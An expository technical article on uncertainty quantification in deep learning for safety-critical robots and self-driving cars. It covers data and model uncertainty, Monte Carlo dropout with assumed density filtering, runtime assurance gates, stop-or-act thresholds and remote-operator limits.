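# Uncertainty quantification in deep learning for safety-critical robots and control

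## Why a robot needs to know when its neural network may be wrong

Uncertainty quantification in deep learning means estimating how wrong each output of a neural network may be. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function roughly reproduces a set of examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. With some warning of a bad output, a car, drone or robot arm can slow down, switch to a simpler controller or ask a person for help.

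Roboticists worried about uncertainty long before they used deep networks. In *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Lee (2025) traces the tradition of probabilistic robotics, in which a robot represents its position and surroundings as probability distributions instead of single best guesses. Minerva, a tour-guide robot built in this tradition, covered more than 44 km among visitors to the Smithsonian during two weeks in 1998. The uncertainty in such systems came mainly from sensor noise, which engineers could model. Lee argues that when a neural network interprets the sensor data, the network's own imperfections also cause errors, and handling them requires new tools.

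### The network inside the control loop

A robot operates in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, perception software turns the measurements into a description of the scene (such as where the lanes and pedestrians are), a planner picks a path, and a controller turns the path into motor commands. The robot's movement then changes what the sensors measure next. A neural network can be used anywhere in this loop. Often it does only the perception, but some networks replace nearly the whole chain, from camera image to steering angle, and others add a small correction to a conventional flight controller.

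A neural network's errors can affect every later stage that relies on its output. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car approaching an intersection. Its perception network detects an oncoming car but misses the flashing indicator. If perception passes on only its best guess, the prediction stage receives no sign that the other car may turn, and the self-driving car drives on. If perception passes on probabilities, the prediction stage can calculate the chance that the other car will cross its path, and the self-driving car can respond in time. This is a thought experiment, and passing on probabilities helps only if the network gave the missed indicator some probability. The time pressure is real, however, because at 30 m/s, with a laser range sensor that reaches about 100 m, predictions extend little more than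 three seconds ahead.

Engineers call such a network a black box, even though they can read every number inside it. There may be millions or billions of these numbers, and in general no single one represents "pedestrian" or "kerb". An engineer can read a hand-written rule to see when it applies, but nobody can work this out for a large trained network by inspecting it. There are also far too many possible camera images to test them all.

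A robot cannot tell from its neural network's output alone whether that output may be wrong. A steering network returns a single angle, such as 4 degrees to the left, whether its input is a sharp picture of a motorway, a picture full of glare, or pure static.

Classifiers look better in this respect, because their answers come with scores. The last step of a typical classifier, the softmax, converts raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

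$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) warns that softmax scores are not calibrated probabilities. Confidence is calibrated when it matches observed frequency, so that 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. Suppose a network's raw scores for car, truck and bicycle are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives "car" 67%. Doubling every raw score the network produces raises "car" to 87%, but the network still picks the same class for every image and so makes the same mistakes. Training pushes the scores towards the right frequencies on the training images, but nothing in the softmax formula keeps them there on new ones. The paper also warns that the softmax has to divide 100% among the classes it has, so a horse on the road is classified as some mixture of car, truck and bicycle, and perhaps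 as a car with very high confidence.

### Poor light and unfamiliar places

A network that maps images from a car's front camera to steering angles might be trained on recordings of ordinary driving in one city. On a clear road in daylight, there is little reason to doubt its output, because the image is sharp and the training set contains thousands like it.

At dusk, with headlights glaring, the lane marking is barely visible in the camera image, so several steering angles fit the image about equally well. This is **data uncertainty** (or *aleatoric* uncertainty), which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. Extra training cannot recover a lane marking that the camera did not record, but a better camera might record it.

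Then the car enters a mountain village with stone walls and no lane markings. The image is sharp, but the training set contains nothing like it. The result is **model uncertainty** (*epistemic* uncertainty), which comes from what the network has not learned, usually because the training set had few similar examples. The village image is an out-of-distribution input. If the car now drives in such villages every day, there is a **distribution shift**, a difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data the network receives in use. A shift in the data should raise the model uncertainty of individual answers, but engineers have to check whether a given estimate does rise.

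The law of total variance puts data and model uncertainty into one equation. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, start from a distribution $q(W)$ over the network's weights $W$, which covers the settings that remain plausible after training. For an image $x$ and a steering angle $y$,

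$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{q(W)}\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x, W]\big)}_{\text{model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_{q(W)}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, W)\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}}$$

When many plausible versions of the network process the same image, each gives an average answer with some spread around it. Model uncertainty is how far the average answers lie from one another, data uncertainty is the typical spread within a single version, and total uncertainty is their sum.

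In an invented example, four versions of the network answer 2, 3, 5 and 6 degrees in the village, each with a variance of 1.5. The answers have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.5, so the total variance is 4. At dusk the four versions answer 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 4.5 degrees, each with a variance of 3.75. The variance between the answers is only 0.25, but the total is again 4. A robot that tracked only the total could not tell these situations apart, although more training data might help in the village and a better camera might help at dusk. If all four versions agreed on the same wrong angle in the village, the variance between their answers, which is the model term, would be zero even though the network was wrong, and the equation would still hold.

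Real images mix the two sources of uncertainty, noisy input and unfamiliar scenes. In *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019) show that a steering network had very low uncertainty on well-lit frames of straight driving and high uncertainty on poorly lit, ambiguous ones. But the well-lit frames were both the least noisy and the most common in training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of noise from that of unfamiliarity. By their account, heavy noise should also raise model uncertainty, even for a familiar scene.

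The definitions are under dispute. Textbooks often describe model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this description conflicts with the field's standard way of measuring model uncertainty. In the proof, all training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the label in a second region equals a hidden bit unrelated to the first region. A million more examples from the first region would leave the uncertainty about the second unchanged, but one example from the second would remove it. The village is a milder case, because another year of city driving may teach the network almost nothing about it, while one afternoon there might teach it a good deal.

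*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) calls the usual discussion of these two kinds of uncertainty incoherent, because researchers use the word "epistemic" for several mathematical quantities that need not agree. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites three studies in which measures of data uncertainty identified unfamiliar inputs better than measures of model uncertainty did, the reverse of what the definitions suggest. The distinction is therefore useful as vocabulary, but a number labelled "epistemic" may not behave as the definition of epistemic uncertainty implies.

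### The argument that integration requires uncertainty estimates

Loquercio and colleagues present a method that adds uncertainty estimates to an already trained network. They introduce it with a general argument about robots, which has the following steps:

1. Robots act on noisy perceptions and approximate models, and a wrong decision can cost the mission or a life.
2. A neural network's predictions are unreliable when noise corrupts the input or when the input lies outside the training distribution.
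3. Neither condition is avoidable, because no sensor is free of noise and no training set covers every edge case.
4. A robot therefore needs to detect unreliable predictions automatically. A measure of uncertainty makes that possible, and it also helps the robot to combine sensors and make decisions.
5. Hence deep learning can be "fully integrated" into a robot only if the robot has some measure of how uncertain each prediction is.

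Steps 1 to 3 are hard to deny, but the argument is weak in the move from step 4 to step 5. Step 4 supports the view that uncertainty estimates are useful, whereas "only if" requires that nothing else would work. Loquercio and colleagues cite Sünderhauf and colleagues in support, but Sünderhauf and colleagues made the weaker claim that it is "important" for full integration that networks reliably estimate their uncertainty.

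The claim also depends on what "fully integrated" means. Sünderhauf and colleagues meant that a robot could treat a network like any other sensor and fuse its output with other measurements by Bayes' rule. For two independent estimates with normally distributed errors, fusion weights each by the inverse of its variance. If a camera network puts an obstacle at 20 m with variance 4, and a radar puts it at 24 m with variance 1, the fused estimate is 23.2 m. If the network wrongly reports a variance of 0.25, the fused estimate moves to 20.8 m. Without a variance for the network, there is no principled way to weight its estimate. On this reading, the "only if" is close to true by definition. If "fully integrated" means "safe enough to use", the claim becomes empirical, and other engineering methods may be alternatives to uncertainty estimates.

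McAllister and colleagues had wanted every component of a self-driving car to accept probability distributions and pass them on, so that no stage makes a hard decision too early. This goes beyond estimating a variance for one output. They also argued that passengers have to *feel* safe before they will use the car, an issue Loquercio and colleagues do not address.

Researchers can run experiments that count crashes or measure tracking errors to test the claim that uncertainty estimates make robots more reliable. The separate claim that people and institutions will not accept black-box models without such estimates needs evidence from passengers, operators and regulators.

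The acceptance claim has less support in these works than its frequent repetition suggests. McAllister and colleagues tie trust mainly to interpretability (the car can explain what it does) and compliance (it follows the law and reasonable requests from passengers). They treat uncertainty as one thing for the car to display, for example through an alarm when it cannot cope. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) says that fully autonomous vehicles need reliable uncertainty estimation to be adopted, but it bases this on difficult roads and safety and gives no evidence about public attitudes. Lee says that confident errors from a black box may lead to mistrust, and illustrates this with a chatbot's wrong answer to a single calculation. These arguments are plausible, but they don't show that a regulator would reject a robot with an excellent safety record because its network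 reported no variance.

### The rival view: build the protection around the network

The main alternative is to leave the network as it is and get safety from redundant sensors, worst-case bounds and independent checks.

Redundancy is the most familiar of these. *True Redundancy*, a page by Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes one channel that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each of which builds a full model of the surroundings. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But the failures may not be independent, because heavy rain or an odd-looking obstacle could defeat both channels together. The case against relying on one channel is still strong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines a braking system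 with a single learned channel and calls that arrangement the weakest for both reliability and safety, because a malfunction in any element compromises the whole system.

A planner can use a worst-case bound on an estimate's error, such as "never more than 5 degrees off", instead of a probable range, such as "probably within 2 degrees". It must then be safe for every value inside the bound. A related approach sets fixed rules for the vehicle's behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call for minimum safety requirements that every self-driving car must satisfy, and a way to verify them. But a car can only follow a rule about its distance to the car in front if it can measure that distance. A worst-case bound is also hard to set for a neural network. A manufacturer can specify the error of a range sensor, but no specification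 gives the largest error a network will make in a village it has never seen.

The independent check is the most developed form of the rival view. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, verified controller stands behind a complex, unverified one and takes over when a monitor detects danger. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when such an arrangement is safe whatever the network proposes. A gate computes a set of permitted actions, and the robot executes the network's proposal only if it lies in that set; otherwise the fallback takes over. The probability of a safety violation over $T$ steps is then at most

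$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{\alpha}_t + \eta$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ bounds the chance that the permitted set at step $t$ contains an unsafe action, and $\eta$ is the risk left over in the design of the fallback. The network does not appear in the formula. Engineers could retrain it, or an adversary could replace it, and the bound would stand.

The guarantee depends on the gate testing the whole set of proposals at once. Suppose it instead tests them one by one and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the network keeps making unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty.

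Independent checks also rely on assumptions and can reduce a system's availability. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such designs usually assume certain components, such as lane detection, are correct. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of monitor on vision-based aircraft landing and found that they caught different threats, but that adding them left the system available too little of the time for safety-critical use. This loss of availability is as much a problem for some uncertainty-based alarms as for the alternatives.

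The gate also needs an estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it. Wan and colleagues show that when the gate's own calculation is deterministic, all the statistical risk comes from this state estimate. The steering network can remain a black box if radar supplies the estimate, but if another neural network does, engineers still need to know how wrong that network may be.

There is also a provable limit on any gate. Suppose a wet road and an icy road produce identical sensor readings but call for different actions. A gate that permits an unsafe action at most 1% of the time can then be useful at most 1% of the time in at least one of the two cases. Better uncertainty estimates would not remove this limit. Even a perfectly calibrated network could only indicate that the road might be wet or icy, and the car would still have to slow down or use another sensor.

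## Deciding what the robot will do when it is unsure

How useful a variance is to the car in the mountain village depends on how the car can respond. A planner that slows the car as uncertainty grows needs a spread in degrees for every camera frame, but the spread can be somewhat off. A switch to a radar-based controller needs only a yes or a no, but needs it before the car leaves its lane. If the car calls a remote operator, the estimate can take a second to compute, but every false alarm takes up the operator's time. Engineers who choose the estimator before the response may find that its output is the wrong kind or arrives too late.

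In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (DATE 2020), Aravantinos and Schlicht complained that researchers cite safety as their reason for estimating uncertainty without explaining the connection. They proposed treating the estimate as a fault detector. Because a fault is either present or absent, they argued, engineers should set a threshold and count how many faults it catches, without having to decide what an uncertainty of 0.3 means. This approach suits decisions such as whether to stop or switch controllers, but it is much less suited to a planner that adjusts speed continuously, because the planner uses the size of the estimate in its calculations.

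*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), which Schlicht also co-wrote, describes a later procedure in which engineers first write down what the estimate is for, then turn that into testable criteria, and only then choose an estimator. An estimate that is only logged for later analysis needs to be right only on average, but one that triggers an action has to be right in each critical situation, and slightly overestimating the uncertainty may even be welcome as a safety margin.

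### Five responses and their dangers

A robot that is unsure is often right to carry on. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may behave exactly as it would have anyway. The danger lies in errors that change the car's path, such as missing a pedestrian.

Slowing down is the least disruptive active response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the network more frames of the same scene. A needless slowdown usually does little harm, so a rough estimate of uncertainty may be enough to trigger one. But a slow car on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it, and an aeroplane that slows too much stalls.

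For cars, the standard response to serious doubt is to stop. Regulations call the end state a *minimal risk condition*, typically a standstill at the roadside. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is only the least risky state available at the time and may not be safe. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected incidents that support this. In Austin, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the travel lanes of a narrow neighbourhood and could not clear the road, and during a power outage stationary cars forced human drivers to swerve around them. A car that stops in the middle of a junction is also at risk from traffic coming from the side. The incidents come from news reports and public records, so they show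 that stopping can do harm but not how often.

A drone in flight cannot just stop. The nearest equivalent is to open a parachute and come down wherever it is. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compared this with a system that uses neural networks to look for a clear landing area and monitors those networks while they run. The monitored landing appeared to be much safer, even though it relied on neural networks, the kind of component that engineers distrust.

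Switching to a simpler controller avoids that dependence if such a controller exists. Ferreira and colleagues note that often none does, because for many tasks nobody can build a controller that works out the robot's surroundings without machine learning. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore does not assume a "catch-all" fallback. For example, a drone that lands as soon as its obstacle detector fails may come down in trees or on a road. The paper's method first identifies *recovery sets*, which are sets of states where the robot can stay safe without the failed network, such as standing still on a field. It then changes the normal flight plan as little as possible so that the drone can always reach one of these sets within a fixed number of steps.

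This fallback also determines what the estimate has to detect. The engineers choose a bound on the perception error, and the monitor must detect when the error exceeds it. A larger bound means the drone abandons its mission less often, but it must keep further from obstacles all the time. Aravantinos and Schlicht regard designing the reaction as architectural work that should be done independently of the machine-learning engineers. In this design the two jobs are hard to separate because both depend on the bound.

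The last response is to ask a person, who can be wrong. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in US cities, has its cars send specific questions to remote agents, whose advice the cars may reject. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary notice from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the car stopped, other vehicles passed the bus, the car asked whether this was a school bus with active signals, the agent said no, and the car drove on. A better uncertainty estimate would not have prevented this, because the car had already asked the right question at the right moment.

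Kröger and Brettin expect such mistakes because operators who have had little to do must suddenly take on a demanding task with incomplete information. The law may also require the car to stop before it calls for help. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that German law requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when a car reaches a system limit or the edge of its approved operating conditions, and a car that needs help may already have reached one of these limits.

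### When stopping is worth its cost

Suppose that acting on the network's output leads to a failure with probability $p$. Let a failure cost $C_f$ and a stop cost $C_s$, and let acting without a failure cost nothing. Acting then costs $pC_f$ on average and stopping always costs $C_s$, so the robot should stop when

$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_f}$$

If stopping has a loss of 1 and a failure has a loss of 1,000, the robot should stop when the probability of failure, $p$, exceeds 0.001. At $p = 0.003$, acting has an expected loss of 3, so the robot should stop even though acting would succeed about 997 times out of 1,000.

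The same rule has existed for classifiers since Chow's work of 1957 and 1970. In the form given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error costs 1, declining to answer costs $c(x)$, and the classifier should decline when its highest class probability is at most $1 - c(x)$. The cost of declining depends on the input $x$, so a robot's threshold for stopping can change with its surroundings. Suppose an error costs 1,000, and a stop costs 1 in a quiet street but 50 in the middle of a junction. The error probability at which the car should stop then rises from 0.001 to 0.05, so it should keep driving through the junction at some levels of doubt that would have stopped it in the street.

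The derivation also assumes that stopping always prevents the failure. If a stop leads to an equally costly failure with probability $q$, its average cost is $C_s + qC_f$, and the threshold becomes $C_s/C_f + q$. A 1% chance of being hit while stationary raises the threshold from 0.001 to 0.011. A team that has never measured $q$ may therefore set the threshold wrong by a factor of ten, even if it knows its estimator in detail.

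With thresholds this low, small errors in $p$ have large effects. Suppose the network puts the chance of failure in heavy rain at 0.0005 when it is really 0.005. The error is less than half a percentage point and would hardly show in a score averaged over all driving. But it makes the robot continue at an average cost of 5 when stopping would cost 1. Checking the estimate also takes many tests. If the true rate were 0.002, twice the threshold, 1,000 independent test cases in rain would still contain no failures about 13.5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, engineers need about 3,000 independent cases with no failures. Consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, so they can't be counted as separate cases.

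In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimates, as a neural network's always are. They prefer to derive the threshold from the costs and the rates of correct and false alarms on real data. This resembles Aravantinos and Schlicht's advice to test the threshold without relying on what the number means. The method needs no calibrated $p$, but the data must still contain enough failures to estimate those rates.

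There is also a theoretical limit to how much abstaining can help. In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) studies yes-or-no problems with noise-free labels, in which a learner must work out from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. The penalty is 1 for abstaining and $K$ for an error. To illustrate one of the results, suppose a robot is safe below some unknown speed and unsafe above it. The robot is unsure only about speeds between the fastest known to be safe and the slowest known to be unsafe, and abstaining in that gap lowers the expected loss by a factor that grows in proportion to $K$. Now suppose the robot is unsafe only within an unknown band of speeds, perhaps because its frame resonates there. A narrow band could lie between any two speeds tested so far, so the robot would have to abstain almost everywhere to be sure of avoiding it. Even with plenty of examples, abstaining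 then lowers the expected loss by only a constant factor, however large $K$ is. Abstaining therefore helps least when hazards are small pockets within otherwise safe conditions, as rare road hazards may well be.

### Metres and operators

The robot's response also determines how quickly it needs an uncertainty estimate. For example, a delivery robot that moves at 7 m/s and receives 10 estimates a second travels 0.7 m between estimates. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it needs another 8.2 m to stop. Some estimators run the network many times on each image. Fifty consecutive runs of 10 ms each would take half a second, in which the robot would travel 3.5 m. The most accurate estimator could therefore be too slow for an emergency stop but fast enough for planning a route.

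Remote help is slower still. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 ms to the company's US centres and 250 ms to those abroad. At 250 ms each way, the illustrative robot would travel 3.5 m before an answer arrived, even if the operator replied instantly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven US companies in 2026, found worst-case delays of up to 500 ms among the companies that gave figures. Several companies replied that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach an operator in time. Asking a person therefore suits a robot that has already stopped or can safely wait, and the robot still needs another response in case no answer arrives in time.

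Operators are also a limited resource. Take an illustrative fleet of 200 vehicles, each of which asks for help once every two hours and occupies an operator for two minutes. The average number of busy operators is

$$200 \times \frac{1}{120\ \text{min}} \times 2\ \text{min} \approx 3.3$$

If requests rise twentyfold, for instance because snow makes every network uncertain at once, the figure is about 67. Averages also understate the staff required. If requests arrive at random and vary in length as standard queueing formulas assume, about two thirds of the cars requesting help would have to wait for a team of four, and the average wait, including cars helped immediately, would be about two minutes. With seven operators, about 6% would have to wait.

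This means the false-alarm rate must be very low. A vehicle that makes 10 estimates a second makes 72,000 in two hours. If any single estimate could trigger a request, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would cause 72 needless requests in that time, but the staffing plan allows for only one request in total. In practice, engineers would combine estimates over several frames, which reduces false alarms but delays true ones.

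Outsiders cannot do this calculation for real fleets because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their cars request help. The number of agents is available for Waymo, which had about 70 on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43.

### Which failures an estimate can catch

Engineers use *hazard analysis* to decide what counts as a failure and how serious it is. They list what could go wrong with the whole vehicle, set safety goals, and work down to requirements for each part. Aravantinos and Schlicht insist on starting with the whole vehicle because a neural network cannot be safe or unsafe on its own. For the network, they prescribe listing its possible faults, then designing a way to detect each one, and then designing a reaction. The list must be more specific than "missed object", since missing a pedestrian and missing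 a bicycle may need different treatment, and an error of 5 degrees in another car's heading may be tolerable where 10 degrees is not.

A detector's *diagnostic coverage* is the share of faults it catches. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the uncertainty estimate catches 90% of these errors. If the robot's reaction always works, one dangerous error gets through every 10,000 hours. If the reaction works only 80% of the time, the system handles 72% of the errors, and one gets through about every 3,600 hours. Even with perfect detection, one would still get through every 5,000 hours, so better coverage alone cannot make up for a poor reaction.

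Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons an automated car might have to stop, and only some of them would show up in a perception network's uncertainty estimate. The table sorts a few from their list, along with other common cases.

| What goes wrong | Can the network's uncertainty reveal it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, or worn lane markings | Often | Another type of sensor, lower speed |
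| A scene unlike the training data | Sometimes | Limits on where the robot may operate |
| The network misses a visible pedestrian | Only if the estimate also covers areas where the network detects nothing | An independent detector |
| No sensor registers an object | No | Further sensors, lower speed near blind spots |
| The specification is wrong | No | Review of the requirements, incident reports |
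| The power supply or radio link fails | No | Hardware diagnostics |

Uncertainty estimates cannot reveal an object that the sensors fail to register. A laser beam passes through a clean glass door, and the camera records the corridor behind it. The input is an ordinary picture of an open corridor, so every plausible version of the network predicts that the way is clear. Uncertainty estimates also cannot reveal a wrong specification, because the network's output may be correct. If the engineers never required the car to treat a stopped school bus differently from a parked lorry, the network can identify the bus with full and justified confidence while the car drives past it.

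Carmakers have a standard called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) for hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) counts a detector's failure to notice an existing object as one of these hazards. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that SOTIF divides situations into known and unknown, safe and unsafe. Engineers try to find the unknown unsafe situations and then make them safe. An uncertainty estimate could help with both tasks, by triggering a response on the road and by marking recordings for engineers to study later. It would miss any unknown hazard that resembles the training data, and it also misses some unfamiliar ones. Schwaiger and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, compared several uncertainty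 methods on image classification and concluded that the methods could not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs on their own.

Ferreira and colleagues propose using the hazard analysis to narrow down which errors a monitor has to catch. For example, an obstacle detector's errors may be dangerous only at certain speeds and distances, and a monitor built for those conditions might do better than one that has to catch every error. In 2024 they knew of no work that had tried this for monitors of neural networks. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) still lists the effect of perception uncertainty on SOTIF analysis as a subject for future research.

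## Adding uncertainty estimates to a network that is already trained

Engineers often have to work with an existing network. A supplier may have delivered it without the training code, or it may have passed months of tests that retraining would invalidate. Loquercio and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It estimates a variance for each output without changing the network's weights. It combines two older techniques, Monte Carlo dropout for model uncertainty and assumed density filtering for data uncertainty.

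### Monte Carlo dropout

A network's layers consist of units, each of which computes one number. Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot lean too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The computer runs the same image through the network $T$ times, each time with different units switched off. The average of the answers $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction, and their spread measures model uncertainty:

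$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - \bar{y})^2$$

The term $\tau^{-1}$ stands for noise in the data. It is the same for every input, so it is no higher for a dusk image with glare than for a clear one.

Gal and Ghahramani proved that training a network with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to approximating a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that puts probabilities on whole functions. Each random selection of units then counts as one plausible version of the network. In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from an observatory in Hawaii, then queried them far outside the period of the data. Every model predicted an implausible value there. With dropout turned off as usual, the network's output gave no indication that the prediction was unreliable. With dropout left on, the predictions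 varied widely across the Monte Carlo passes.

Loquercio and colleagues suggest that the spread should be larger for unfamiliar images because a large network builds redundant representations of common images but not of rare ones. Losing some units would then change its output less for a common image than for a rare one. This is an intuition, and some of the experiments described below count against it.

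### Passing sensor noise through the layers

Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, replaced each value passing through a network with a mean and a variance. At the input, the mean is the pixel's value and the variance is that of the camera's noise. Each layer then computes the mean and variance of its outputs from those of its inputs. The technique is called assumed density filtering because it assumes after every layer that the values follow independent normal distributions.

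For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $A$ and adds an offset $b$, the rules are

$$\mu' = A\mu + b, \qquad v' = (A \circ A)\,v$$

where $A \circ A$ means that each weight is squared. A unit that adds three times one input to twice another, each with variance 0.01, has variance $(9 + 4) \times 0.01 = 0.13$.

Many networks follow such a layer with a *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If its input is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $v = \sigma^2$, its output has

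$$m = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad v' = (\mu^2 + v)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - m^2$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. (Gast and Roth print $\mu$ instead of $\mu^2$ in the formula for the variance, which looks like a typing error.) An input with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

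Gast and Roth's network estimates uncertainty in one pass. On the task of predicting how each pixel moves between two video frames, it processed 38 frames a second, compared with 106 for an ordinary network and 3 for a dropout version that used 30 passes. However, Gast and Roth trained their network with the variances already in place, and they deliberately left out model uncertainty.

The independence assumption is usually false. Suppose two units copy the same pixel, whose noise has variance 1. A later unit that subtracts one copy from the other always outputs zero, so its variance is 0, but assumed density filtering gives 2. A unit that adds the copies has variance 4, but assumed density filtering still gives 2. Such correlations are common in image networks because neighbouring units read overlapping patches, so the estimated variance can be too high or too low.

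The normal assumption is also false after a ReLU, whose output has a spike at zero. This may matter less, because the next layer adds up many such values, and sums of many weakly related values tend towards a normal distribution. In *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (2023), a related scheme accurately reproduced the mean and variance of random simulations of a dynamical system, which is somewhat encouraging. Loquercio and colleagues report no such check, but engineers could run one on a steering network by adding simulated camera noise to one image thousands of times and measuring how much the steering angle varies.

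Assumed density filtering measures how sensitive the output is to input noise of a stated size, but camera noise is only one source of data uncertainty. A sharp picture of a fork in the road has two correct steering angles, yet slight noise in the pixels may hardly change the network's answer. The method would then return a small variance even though the scene is ambiguous. Glare, fog and mud on the lens also don't behave like independent noise in each pixel.

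### Combining the two techniques

The combined method has four steps:

1. Engineers take the sensor's noise variance from its data sheet or measure it. For the steering camera, Loquercio and colleagues assumed 2 grey levels.
2. They replace each layer with the version that handles means and variances, and keep the trained weights.
3. The computer runs the image through this network $T$ times with dropout on. Pass $t$ returns a mean $\mu_t$ and a data variance $v_t$.
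4. The average of the means, $\bar{\mu}$, is the prediction. The total variance is

$$\sigma_{tot} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v_t + (\mu_t - \bar{\mu})^2\right]$$

Suppose four passes return steering angles of 0.10, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.10 radians, each with a data variance of 0.0004. The mean is 0.10, and the squared distances from it are 0, 0.0016, 0.0016 and 0, which average 0.0008. Adding the data variance gives $\sigma_{tot}$ = 0.0012. Despite its symbol, $\sigma_{tot}$ is a variance, so the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.035 radians or 2 degrees. A planner that used 0.0012 as the standard deviation would understate the spread by a factor of 29.

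This formula follows from the law of total variance, with $T$ random passes used in place of all plausible versions of the network. The proof is valid under the dropout distribution and the independence assumption, but it does not establish that either is realistic.

Loquercio and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that sensor noise affects model uncertainty. This effect comes from the ReLU. For an input with mean −1, the output is 0 if the variance is 0, but has a mean of 0.08 if the variance is 1. Noise therefore shifts the means $\mu_t$ and can change how far apart they are. The formulas don't guarantee that the means move further apart, and in a network without ReLUs or similar functions, noise would not affect them at all.

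The repeated passes make the method slow. With 20 passes, it produced about ten steering estimates a second on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Loquercio and colleagues saw little improvement with more than 20 passes. Networks with memory are even slower because each pass has to reprocess the whole sequence of images.

### Choosing the dropout rate after training

Engineers can reuse the dropout rate from training if the network had one. For a network trained without dropout, Loquercio and colleagues try 20 rates between 0 and 1, spaced logarithmically, and keep the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL), a score that penalises both large errors and wrongly stated uncertainty:

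$$\sum_{d}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma_{tot}^{d} + \frac{(y^{d} - \hat{y}^{d})^2}{2\sigma_{tot}^{d}}\right]$$

The chosen dropout rate can be very low. A sample command in the code that Loquercio and colleagues released sets it to 0.02 for an image classifier, perhaps because a network trained without dropout quickly loses accuracy as units are dropped.

If every image had the same variance, the best variance would equal the mean squared error. Suppose that error is 0.0012 and sensor noise accounts for 0.0004. The search then favours a rate whose spread adds about 0.0008, whatever caused the remaining error. Wrong labels and ambiguous roads would raise this "model uncertainty" just as gaps in the training data would.

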